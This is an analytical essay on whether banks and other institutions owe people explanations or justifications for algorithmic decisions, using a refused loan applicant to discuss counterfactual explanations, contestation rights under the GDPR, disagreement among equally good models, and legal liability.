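They imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a crash and asks why it happened. The investigator's report describes the forces on the wheel hub and the molecular structure of the bodywork. This may all be true, but the driver wants to know why the wheel came off when Ford had serviced the car a month earlier. If Ford answered her with only this physical description, it would be evading her question.

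Gillis and Simons think that explanations of models often allow the same evasion. Facebook could offer a tool that showed users how their news feed would change if they were female, lived in California or posted fewer photographs of cats. Many users would feel that Facebook had explained itself, even though it hadn't told them why it ranks posts by engagement.

They would therefore change both what the institution has to justify and to whom. It would have to justify its choices in building the system, including what to predict, which past data to learn from and which inputs to use, mainly to a regulator. A bank might have to say why it predicts default rather than whether borrowers can afford their instalments, or why it learned from loans made in good economic years. A regulator has the expertise to assess the answers and can see patterns across thousands of decisions. The GDPR already provides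 one suitable instrument, the data protection impact assessment, which an organisation carries out before using a risky system. Unlike the rules on solely automated decisions, it also covers systems that leave part of the decision to a person.

This puts pressure on the people who made the choices but does little for the applicant, because a good justification for using a model does not automatically justify each decision made with it. A regulator might approve everything about the bank's system, and the bank might still refuse her because of someone else's debt.

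In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) calls technical explanations of credit scores under EU law a "regulatory fiction" in which the lender formally complies with a duty of transparency but the customer learns nothing she can use. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, calls for "justifiable AI" that can show its decisions fit society's rules and norms.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at an idea, and the context of justification is how they support it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and pictured a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because of the evidence, to which the snake was irrelevant. The same distinction underlies the usual defence of judges who decide by a hunch. Górski thinks that methods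 such as SHAP describe only the discovery. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Explanation methods describe how a model reached a score, and they developed to meet the needs of engineers.
2. Consumers have a right to an explanation so that they can understand a decision and protect their interests.
3. The raw output of these methods does not give consumers knowledge they can act on.
4. The right must therefore include a justification, which sets out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading from them to the decision.

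Górski supports the third step with his own experiments, in which lawyers saw passages of text with marks on the fragments that had mattered most to a model's classification. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of the marks. To support the fourth step, he compares the bank to a court that consults an expert. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank should likewise not be able to justify its decision merely by saying that a credit score decided it.

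The third step is convincing for raw numbers but not for explanations in general. An applicant can easily use the information that she would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt, even though software produced it. In one of Górski's examples, an explanation attributes 40% of a rejection to the applicant being 55. This might be the most useful thing she could learn, because she could object to the use of her age, which a well-written justification might never mention. Górski recognises that explanations can help in this way.

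### Justifications that fit any decision

The main objection to relying on justification is that someone who writes one afterwards can usually find one. Suppose a bank accepts ten grounds for refusal, such as high debt or a short time in a job, and each applies to a fifth of applicants. If the grounds were independent of one another, the share of applicants with at least one of them would be

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

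The bank could refuse almost nine in ten applicants for any reason and still send each of them a letter containing a true fact and an acceptable ground for refusal. In practice the grounds would overlap, which would lower that proportion, but the bank could raise it again by adding more grounds to the list.

Górski's proposal would make such letters easy to produce. He suggests that a language model could write the justification from the applicant's file and the output of explanation methods. Because language models sometimes invent facts, he would add a layer of logical rules to support the model. These rules might stop the letter from mentioning a debt that does not exist. But if the applicant's friends had counted against her in the bank's model, the letter could still cite a real debt as the reason. The output of the explanation methods connects the letter to the cause of the decision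 only as far as those methods are faithful to the bank's model.

The usual reply, as with judges, is that readers can assess an argument whatever its origin. Whether this reply works for the bank depends on how much choice the standard leaves it. If the law required lenders to refuse applicants whose debt exceeds their means, the refusal would be correct whatever had caused it, because no lender could lawfully have decided otherwise. But if the law only allowed lenders to refuse such applicants, the bank could lend to most people with debts like hers and refuse only those with certain friends. Every refusal would comply with the standard, but the standard would not explain why the bank had refused those people and not the others.

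Where the bank has a choice, its justification must be connected to the real cause of the refusal. If lowering the applicant's debt in the file turns the refusal into an approval, the debt made a difference. If it doesn't, the debt may still have been sufficient for refusal, because another input might also have been sufficient by itself. An engineer can then remove the suspect input, her friends' data, and see whether she would still have been refused. An examiner can also check whether the bank lends to other people with the same debt and income.

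None of these tests requires anyone to follow several hundred trees. Gillis and Simons are right that justification requires explanation, but the explanation can be modest. It has to show that the stated ground was enough to produce the refusal and that the bank applies it to everyone, but not how much each input contributed to the score.

### Why the bank might owe her either

So far the argument has assumed that the bank owes the applicant something. Vredenburgh begins her defence of that assumption with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest, try and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. He has no say in the rules, cannot adapt his behaviour to them and cannot contest a mistake. Vredenburgh calls the abilities he lacks "informed self-advocacy" and divides them into representation (influencing the rules), agency (planning one's life around them) and accountability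 (getting mistakes and unfairness put right).

She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Justifying such a limit requires showing that it protects an important interest from a real threat, that nothing less would protect it equally well, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes. She argues that a right to explanation passes this test in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. The applicant can avoid a particular bank, but can hardly avoid all lenders if people need credit to study or buy a home.

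The three abilities require different information. To plan, the applicant needs causal knowledge, which for Vredenburgh means knowledge about people in general, such as what tends to help borrowers repay, and not the history of her own score. To influence the rules or hold the bank to them, she needs to know the rules and the main reasons for them. Vredenburgh's example is Kyle Behm, who applied in 2012 and 2013 for a series of low-skilled jobs that used personality tests in hiring, and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Most people in Behm's position would not have known what the test was meant to measure, or why employers' use of it might be objectionable.

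A right like this could be expensive, because simple explanations may be too crude to help and personal ones may cost too much to produce. Vredenburgh proposes that organisations state their rules in general terms and that people get free help from experts, like the caseworkers who help welfare claimants. She points to Australian government software that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Seasonal workers therefore seemed to have earned money in weeks when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge mistaken debts without knowing how the software had handled their own files.

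The Australian software had a simple rule that could be published. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies partly on simpler imitations, and she describes such explanations as "both possible and cheap". Research on faithfulness makes it doubtful that they are good enough. If an imitation gives a different result from the real model in one case in ten, the published rules will be wrong for a tenth of applicants, who will not know they are affected. Vredenburgh accepts that some procedures can only be explained inaccurately. Her right would forbid such procedures where the stakes are high, where they distribute harms or things people are entitled to, and where people cannot learn how to meet the criteria.

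Other philosophers doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. Cordasco and Véliz argued in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026 that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. They add that when the criteria cannot be specified in advance and have to emerge from experience, requiring such explanations makes decisions less accurate, whether a person or a machine decides. They think decision-makers still sometimes owe full explanations, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The point about criteria applies to only part of the loan decision, because a bank can announce in advance that it will not lend to people who could not afford the instalments, even though it cannot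 announce a formula that its algorithm has yet to find.

### When accuracy might be enough

Suppose a bank has a neural network that predicts default better than any scorecard, but nobody can explain its scores. Of 10,000 applicants, 8,000 would repay. The network refuses 300 of those 8,000, and the scorecard refuses 600. If the bank chooses the scorecard so that it can give reasons, 300 more people who would have repaid go without a loan.

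In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should put accuracy before explainability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories, meanwhile, have harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease recurs, which clinical trials later refuted. London argues that where people understand causes so poorly, a tested result deserves more trust than a plausible explanation of why it should work. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes his warning that putting explainability before accuracy can harm "patients whose diseases go undiagnosed". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also recommends judging automated decisions by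 their outcomes, because the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from such systems.

London would restrict each system to the exact task on which tests have shown it to be accurate, because a model that is accurate for one task can be harmful when used for another. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Those with asthma did have a lower risk, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct for patients who received the usual treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

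London's argument is harder to apply to loans. Doctors can often establish later whether a patient had the disease, but a bank does not find out whether someone it refused would have repaid. A real bank could therefore only estimate the figures of 300 and 600, unless it lent to some of the people its model rejected. Also, a doctor and a patient both want the right diagnosis, whereas an accurate prediction of default mainly serves the bank. The prediction's accuracy does not settle whether the bank may use information about the applicant's friends to make it.

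Accuracy provides a kind of justification, since the bank can say that no other method would make fewer mistakes. Buijsman links this view to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial, for example, is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and individual verdicts are acceptable if the court followed the procedure. But a trial also gives the defendant a lawyer, a chance to answer the evidence and usually a right to appeal. A wrongly refused applicant who is told only that the bank's network is usually right has no evidence to respond to.

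### What job to give the model

Buijsman separates two kinds of reasons for requiring explanations. Outcome-based reasons concern the quality of decisions. Procedural reasons concern how the process treats people, including whether they can present their case and keep some control over their lives. These procedural reasons would matter even if the results stayed the same.

London argues from outcomes, and Buijsman's first reply does too. He argues that the accuracy of the final decision is what counts, and that in important matters a person usually makes that decision with the model's help. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they mostly kept their own answer when the system's answer differed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed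 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one.

These experiments show that a more accurate model does not always lead to better decisions, but they do not show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have produced little or no improvement in such studies, though he expects better methods to help more. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better decisions despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based reason to reject it.

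The bank's network might well qualify if the bank let it decide alone. Explanations could make up for the scorecard's lower accuracy by helping people get mistakes corrected. But the scorecard wrongly refused 600 people and the network 300, so more than half of the 600 would have to get their refusals corrected before the scorecard did better, even if nobody the network refused ever got a correction. That seems unlikely, because although an applicant can prove that a debt is not hers, she can hardly prove that she would have repaid a loan she never got.

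The case against the network therefore rests mainly on procedural reasons. Vredenburgh's criteria would probably exclude it, at least where credit counts as an entitlement, because applicants could not learn how to satisfy the network. Buijsman also gives these reasons weight, but he does not think they require a ban on opaque models. He thinks somebody must be able to explain the final decision. Whether anyone can depends on the model's role, and the problem arises when its output is more or less the decision and a person only checks it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate in medicine, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explainability.

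Buijsman gives examples of better roles for AI. One hospital system suggests which tests would most reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rather than predicting the diagnosis itself. The doctor then decides from test results that she understands. A health insurer uses software to pay the highest-scoring claims automatically, and employees assess the rest without AI. Anyone whose claim is rejected can ask the employee who rejected it for the reason.

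The bank could copy the insurer. The network would approve the applicants with the best scores and pass the other files to loan officers, who would not see the scores and would apply a written rule about what people can afford. Each refusal would then have a reason that an officer had acted on, so the bank would not have to construct a justification afterwards. The arrangement would cost money and probably reduce accuracy somewhat. The officers would also know that none of the files they received had scored well enough for automatic approval, which might make them stricter.

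Having a loan officer review the applicants the network doesn't approve would still leave one difference unexplained. Suppose two women with the same income and debts apply on the same day. The network approves one immediately, perhaps because of who her friends are, and sends the other to a loan officer, who refuses her because her debt exceeds her means. The officer can explain and justify that refusal, but nobody can tell the second woman why the first didn't have to pass the same test.

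## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

An applicant who is refused a loan can accept the decision as valid and change her circumstances to get a different one, which is called recourse. She can also contest the decision by challenging it as wrong and asking the bank to correct it. Freiesleben and colleagues explain the difference by what the applicant believes. If she seeks recourse, she accepts that she would not have repaid the loan and wants to become someone who would. An applicant who contests the refusal thinks that she would have repaid the loan and that only the decision has to change.

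These responses require different information. Suppose the applicant owes €5,000, but the bank has added €8,000 owed by someone with the same name. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt. She could take this as advice to pay off €3,000, but it also implies that the bank would have lent to her if she had owed €10,000. Since she owes half that, the bank's record must be wrong. The software could equally have produced another true explanation, that she needed sixteen more months in her job. That would be useful if she was willing to wait, but it wouldn't help her discover the mistake.

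Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, because a loan applicant trusts the decision and wants advice about the next one. Contestation concerns a past decision, and the bank may prefer that she never finds any error in it. One counterfactual explanation can rarely serve both purposes, because a challenge often concerns things she can't change, such as her age or race.

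The 2017 paper that proposed counterfactual explanations recommended them both for contesting a decision and for learning what to change to get a better one. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that the 2017 paper's only example of a successful challenge involved inaccurate or missing data. For other challenges, the 2017 paper conceded that people would probably need to understand the model's logic. Selbst and Barocas also object that advice about what to change shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the system's designers to the person it affects.

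Some writers use the terms differently. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) treats recourse as one part of contestability. Keeping the two separate makes it easier to see that a bank could give excellent advice about reapplying and still offer no way to correct a mistake.

### What a right to contest might contain

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly concerned checks on whole systems. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people also need an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. They classify such rights in two ways. A contestation rule sets out the details in advance, such as how to complain and by when, while a contestation standard only establishes the right and leaves the details to others. A right can also be purely procedural, or it can include substantive grounds on which a challenge should succeed.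 For a refused loan, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The bank must review a refusal within 30 days of a written complaint | The bank must also reverse a refusal that resulted from wrong data |
| Standard | Applicants may contest a refusal | Applicants may contest a refusal that resulted from wrong data |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but it sets no deadline or procedure for a challenge and does not specify what an applicant must show to win. A bank that has refused someone a loan could therefore read her complaint, run the same model on the same data and confirm the refusal.

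*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises Kaminski and Urban's view that an effective contestation mechanism could include meaningful notice and explanation, human review, and a process for correcting mistakes. It also reports an argument that the organisation using the AI should have to prove that its decision was fair, because otherwise the applicant, who has much less evidence, would have to prove that it was unfair.

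Stewart (2026) argues that an explanation without evidence does not allow a meaningful challenge. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. In an analysis of 168 legal cases, Stewart found that challengers first had to obtain evidence and then satisfy the legal rules on liability. Challenges by people without access to evidence almost never succeeded. Cases that reach a court are unusual, and people with stronger cases may find it easier to obtain evidence, so this does not prove that lack of access caused those challenges to fail. But the finding is consistent with the loan example, where the applicant cannot dispute a debt she doesn't know the bank has counted.

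### Explanations and human intuition

An explanation might still help the applicant if it reveals something that makes no sense. Selbst and Barocas distinguish learned models that are inscrutable, which people cannot follow even when they can inspect them, from those that are nonintuitive, which people can follow without seeing why their patterns should hold. Explanation methods address only inscrutability. People judge whether a pattern is a good basis for decisions by comparing it with what they already know about the world.

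Showing people what a model relies on can work very well as a way to reveal its mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs, and found that it relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. Anyone can see that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, and can guess that the wolves had more often been photographed in snow. Doctors could similarly see that something was wrong with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.

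Many patterns are not obviously right or wrong. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. This might reflect something about their character or be a coincidence. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, even a doctor might not have known whether the pattern was right.

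People are also good at inventing explanations for patterns that aren't real. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had been in the snow, and realised that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not expect, and intuition is least helpful for judging those patterns. Like Gillis and Simons, Selbst and Barocas therefore want companies to account for the choices they made in building a model, but that would not show an applicant whether her own refusal was a mistake.

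### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues define more precisely what such a mistake would be. They assume that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let $y$ be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is to approve her exactly when $y=1$:

$$d^*=y$$

The bank cannot know $y$ in advance, so it relies on her data $x$ and a threshold $\tau$ for the risk it will accept. The epistemically correct decision is the one her data warrant:

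$$d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the true probability that someone with her data will repay. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and 40% of people with her data repay, refusing her is epistemically correct. The refusal is still normatively incorrect if she is one of the 40%.

The bank doesn't know the true probability and may not know her true data, so it decides using a model's estimate $\hat p$ and the data on file, $\tilde x$. The refusal can be wrong because the estimate is wrong, the data are wrong, or accurate data still give a misleading picture of her. She can contest it on normative grounds if it differs from $d^*$, and on epistemic grounds if it differs from $d(x)$.

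"Normative" here refers only to the bank's own aims. An applicant who thinks that no bank should consider her friends' defaults has a moral objection, and possibly a legal one, which this scheme deliberately leaves out. The narrower approach has the advantage that an applicant can contest a decision without having to change the bank's principles. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to be settled by negotiation, where it helps to show the bank that it has failed by its own standards.

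### Why a strange explanation is not enough

The three researchers then tested whether explanations and intuition together can show that a decision is wrong. They trained a decision tree on the German loan data and looked for refused applicants with very close counterfactuals. One person had asked to borrow 1,344 and would have been approved for 1,382. It seems absurd to refuse someone a loan but approve a slightly larger one. The paper uses the term "continuity rule" for the intuition that two such similar applications should get the same decision.

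If the intuition is sound in this case, the model must have got one of the two applications wrong, because it treated them differently. But the mistake could be the approval of the larger loan. The paper proves that such a conflict implies only that there is an epistemically incorrect decision somewhere near the applicant. It also gives a counterexample to the stronger claim that her own refusal is incorrect.

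In the counterexample, the bank knows one number about each person, $x$, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals the true probability of repayment. The threshold is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the probability as $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5, and as $2-2x$ otherwise. Consider an applicant at 0.20 and a counterfactual at 0.26, close enough to count as a neighbour:

| | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
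|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant is right that the two cases should get the same decision, but that decision should be a refusal. If the bank corrected its model, she still would not get the loan, and anyone at 0.26 would lose theirs.

A conflict between a person's intuition and a LIME explanation can prove even less. For somebody at $x = 0.60$, the model's estimate is 0.80 and falls as $x$ rises, although the true probability increases. LIME's explanation would describe this accurately, and the person would rightly find it strange. Yet the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that person, even though its estimates are wrong. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that produces if-then rules. A conflict between one of these rules and a sound intuition can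 show that a nearby decision is wrong, but not which one.

The intuitions can also be mistaken. A bank has a good reason to treat otherwise similar applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out the loan.

Although these results concern proof, a strange explanation may still be a good reason to look more closely. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets a triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review. It meets an overturning standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. The borrower who needed to ask for 38 more would have a good claim to a review, but could not demand the loan on that evidence alone.

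### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement among equally well-supported models. Engineers make some training choices for good reasons and others by habit or at random, such as the seed for the random number generator. Different choices can produce models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

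Suppose the bank trains ten equally supported models, and seven refuse the applicant while three approve her. Her data warrant either a refusal or an approval, although nobody knows which. If they warrant a refusal, three of the ten models are wrong about her. If they warrant an approval, seven are. A model chosen at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

$$\hat\theta=\min(0.7,\,0.3)=0.3$$

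The calculation assumes that the bank has the right data about her. It applies to the bank's procedure in general only if the ten models are a random sample of those the procedure could have produced and the bank chose them without considering her case. The bank must also have no good reason to trust one model more than the others.

The 0.3 figure is an estimate of the bound from only ten models, and such estimates tend to be too low. If the procedure produced refusing and approving models equally often, the true bound would be 0.5. But most samples of ten would split unevenly by chance, and the formula always uses the smaller share, so the average estimate would be about 0.38.

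The bound of 0.3 applies to a model chosen at random, but the applicant is dealing with a particular model that has already refused her, so 0.3 is not the probability that her refusal is wrong. If her data warrant a refusal, that model's decision is correct regardless of what the other nine decide. If all ten models refused her, the estimated bound would be zero, but the refusal could still be wrong, because the models were all trained on the same records and may share the same mistake.

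How widely the models' estimates vary also matters. If all ten are close to the threshold, she is a borderline case. If some are far above it and others far below, the models have not learned much about people like her, and a loan officer who looked at her file might do better. In both cases, a split of seven to three shows that her refusal depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, not that the bank should have approved her. That seems a strong reason to review the decision but a weak one to reverse it automatically.

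### Wrong data and overlooked facts

The applicant has a much stronger case if the bank used wrong data about her. She has to prove what the correct data are and show that the model would have approved her with them. If the model makes epistemically correct decisions, the bank was wrong to refuse her. The bank can hardly deny that the model makes such decisions, because it relies on the same model to judge everyone else.

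To make this argument, she needs to see the data the bank used. She also needs what the paper calls "what-if access", the ability to run the model on a limited number of inputs she chooses. Finding a mistake is not enough by itself. In the earlier model with four scores, correcting her debt from high to low would raise her score from 0.3 to 0.4, still below the 0.6 she needs. The bank should correct its record, but the correction would not entitle her to the loan.

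Such errors also affect people who depend on public support. Columbia University's *contestability and law* discusses *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), an American case about people refused benefits because of a database error. It also notes that a federal committee set up in 1972 had already recommended a right to correct inaccurate records.

The remaining kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model did not use. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, she might produce handwritten notes and early drafts. The loan applicant might have a contract for a permanent job that starts next month. Refusing her the loan may be correct on the data the bank used, but incorrect once the bank considers the contract.

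Freiesleben and colleagues defend this with the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1947. It requires people to base their beliefs on all the evidence available. Suppose a bank's model has the same data on each of 100 applicants, 40 of whom would repay, and the bank lends only to people with more than a 50% chance of repaying. It refuses them all and is wrong about 40. Now suppose 30 of them can show a permanent contract, and 24 of those 30 would repay. If the bank approves the 30 and refuses the other 70, it makes 22 mistakes instead of 40, because 6 of the 30 default and 16 of the 70 would have repaid.

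If a bank makes the best possible predictions from its evidence and lends to anyone more likely than not to repay, extra evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes. The paper's theorem leaves out the condition on the lending threshold, but the result isn't guaranteed without it. A bank that requires a 90% chance of repayment knowingly refuses many people who would repay, and more evidence could lead it to refuse more of them. Extra evidence still never increases that bank's expected total of mistakes if each default is counted as nine mistaken refusals.

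In practice, the bank has no model that includes the new contract, so the applicant has to persuade someone there that it matters enough. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that people dealing with government systems have a similar right to present relevant factors that the system left out. Some mistakes would still be impossible to catch. If all the evidence suggests that an applicant will default, but she later wins the lottery and could have repaid, nobody could have known this when the bank refused her.

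### Which failures counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote instead start with ways in which a decision can go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would reveal each one. Their conclusion is mostly pessimistic, even though they use the lower, triggering standard.

A decision may be discriminatory. Kyle Behm, who was rejected for a series of jobs after taking personality tests, needed to know whether a different test result would have got him an interview. A program that searches for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision might have shown only that he needed more work experience, which could also be true. Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that shows the decision depended on a forbidden trait, even if it isn't the smallest change.

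There may be many such counterfactuals to check. A model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were different. Three yes-or-no traits give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Behm would also have needed more than a counterfactual, because he would have had to show both that his low score resulted from his bipolar disorder and that the disorder did not affect how he did the job.

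Another failure occurs when a generally sound pattern does not apply to a particular person. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and that his risk would not be high if he ate meat. This is plausible, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual about meat could help him see the mistake only if he happened to receive it, rather than a different one, and knew enough medicine to interpret it. His diagnosis is the kind of overlooked fact that Freiesleben and colleagues describe.

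Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find errors in the data, because they may not include the incorrect item. It would be simpler for the bank to show the applicant her record and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote would keep counterfactuals but let the applicant choose them. She could ask the model several questions, such as whether it would have approved her without the €8,000 debt. The bank would then find it harder to give her only the explanations that suit it. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asked enough might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

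She might also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. A good doctor knows what to ask, and Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could similarly help people choose their questions and use the answers. They also propose giving people a short document about the model, perhaps listing the inputs that matter most on average. These measures would cost more than sending a single counterfactual. Huang and Grote present them as one possible design, but doubt that counterfactuals alone will be enough.

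### How experts connect explanation and contestation

For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or challenge decisions. They also advised both a fictional welfare recipient whom an algorithm had flagged for possible fraud and the agency that used the algorithm. The researchers based the case on a French system that covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation.

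The experts often said that people need an explanation before they can contest a decision. As one put it, "contesting presupposes understanding." They used "explanation" in two senses. Descriptive explainability concerns how the system works, while normative explainability concerns the rules and reasons behind its decisions and its use, including who is in charge. One expert observed that a description is not enough to support a challenge, because it cannot show whether a decision is correct or legitimate.

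The participants had a clearer idea of explanation than of contestation. When they sorted the cards, they often put everything about transparency into one group but spread the means of contestation over several groups, such as appeals, judicial remedies and audits. They distinguished going to court from using a mediator or ombudsperson, and individual challenges from collective ones.

The experts valued collective challenges because they doubted an individual could do much about a badly designed system. One said of the welfare recipient that "she doesn't stand a chance", because the indicators in the model worked against people like her and she could hardly change them. An explanation of her own case would not reveal this pattern, which is visible only across many decisions. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025)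 similarly reports that people may want to contest a system's goal, its data or the use of automation at all. The three kinds of evidence Freiesleben and colleagues propose would not support a challenge to the goal, because they take the decision-maker's aims as given.

The interviews record the views of a small group of specialists and don't test whether explanations help people win a challenge to a decision. In one earlier experiment that Schmude and colleagues cite, explanations alone did not lead people to question the decision-making process. In another, counterfactuals did, because they revealed inconsistencies in the system.

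### Cost, gaming and conflicting interests

Training ten boosted-tree models instead of one is unlikely to be a serious expense for a bank, which could use the same ten for every applicant. Training ten large neural networks would cost much more. Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that each extra model would have to meet the bank's standards of fairness and accountability.

The staff needed to consider new evidence would probably cost more than the computing. One expert in the interview study warned that an agency that did this properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation cannot support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate them. This argument is persuasive for mortgages or welfare benefits, but less so for very small loans, where a review could cost more than the bank would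 earn and the bank might not offer the loans if it had to provide reviews.

People could also use what-if access to game the system by finding out which answers lead to approval and giving those. The danger depends on the input. An applicant who learns that she should describe the purpose of the loan differently can simply do so, but if she learns that she needs less debt and the bank checks her debts with a credit agency, she generally has to repay some of them to benefit. Huang and Grote add that people who are already privileged find it easier to adapt to a model, so gaming could increase inequality. Limiting the number of what-if questions would reduce gaming, but it would also make it harder for honest applicants to find mistakes.

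The bank would also supply most of the evidence against itself. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that their account works best when both sides want the same thing. Their interests partly align, because a bank loses business when it refuses someone who would have repaid. But a bank wanting to avoid challenges could train ten nearly identical models and report that they all agreed. The paper requires a random sample of models to prevent this, but leaves open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate between the two sides.

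### Whether the law already provides this evidence

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, people in the EU arguably already have rights to these kinds of evidence under the GDPR. *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* also treats the right to contest as a due process provision that requires some transparency.

The claim is strongest for wrong data. The GDPR lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected, whether or not a machine made the decision. The argument is also good for overlooked facts, since Article 22 gives people a right to express their point of view. However, that right applies only when the decision is based solely on automated processing, and the article does not specify how much weight the bank must give to what the applicant says.

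The argument for what-if access is weaker. Such access would show how different data change the result, as the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case, but a company could do that with a few examples it chose itself. The judgment does not give the applicant a right to choose the what-if questions.

The argument is weakest for disagreement among models. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on Recital 71, which calls on organisations to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. A bank could say it complied by testing its one model carefully. Since the Court of Justice requires an explanation of what the company actually applied to the person's data, the bank could also argue that it doesn't have to train, or even mention, nine other models that played no part in the refusal.

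## Establishing fault, discrimination and responsibility

An applicant who contests a refusal asks the bank to change its decision. If the refusal has already cost her money, such as the deposit on a flat she could no longer buy, she may also want a court to order the bank to compensate her. To get compensation, she has to prove more than a wrong decision, and much of what she has to prove concerns facts outside the model.

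### What a court has to find

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi et al., 2022) distinguishes three legal routes to compensation. Under fault-based liability, the injured person must show that somebody failed to take the care the law requires and that this caused the damage. Under product liability, she must show that a defect in a product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Under strict liability, she need only show that a risk for which the defendant is legally responsible led to harm. A discrimination claim depends instead on whether someone treated her worse because of a protected trait such as ethnicity, or applied a neutral rule that put her group at an unjustified disadvantage.

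| What she must prove | What an explanation of her score could contribute |
|---|---|
| Lack of care | A clue about which input to investigate, but nothing about how the bank chose, tested or maintained the model |
| Defect | Evidence of a strange output, but not of how safe the product should have been |
| Causation | Whether an input changed the output, but not what the output led to |
| Harm | Nothing |
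| Unequal treatment | Whether the trait itself changed the output, but not whether other inputs stood in for it |

Suppose the bank refused her because of the €8,000 debt that belongs to someone with the same name. An engineer deletes the debt, reruns the model and gets an approval. This proves that the wrong entry caused the refusal, but not that anyone was careless. The score would have been the same whether the bank had matched records by name alone or a credit agency had made a rare slip despite good checks. The evidence about carelessness is in the two companies' procedures. Whether the refusal cost her the deposit depends on other facts, such as whether another lender would have lent to her in time.

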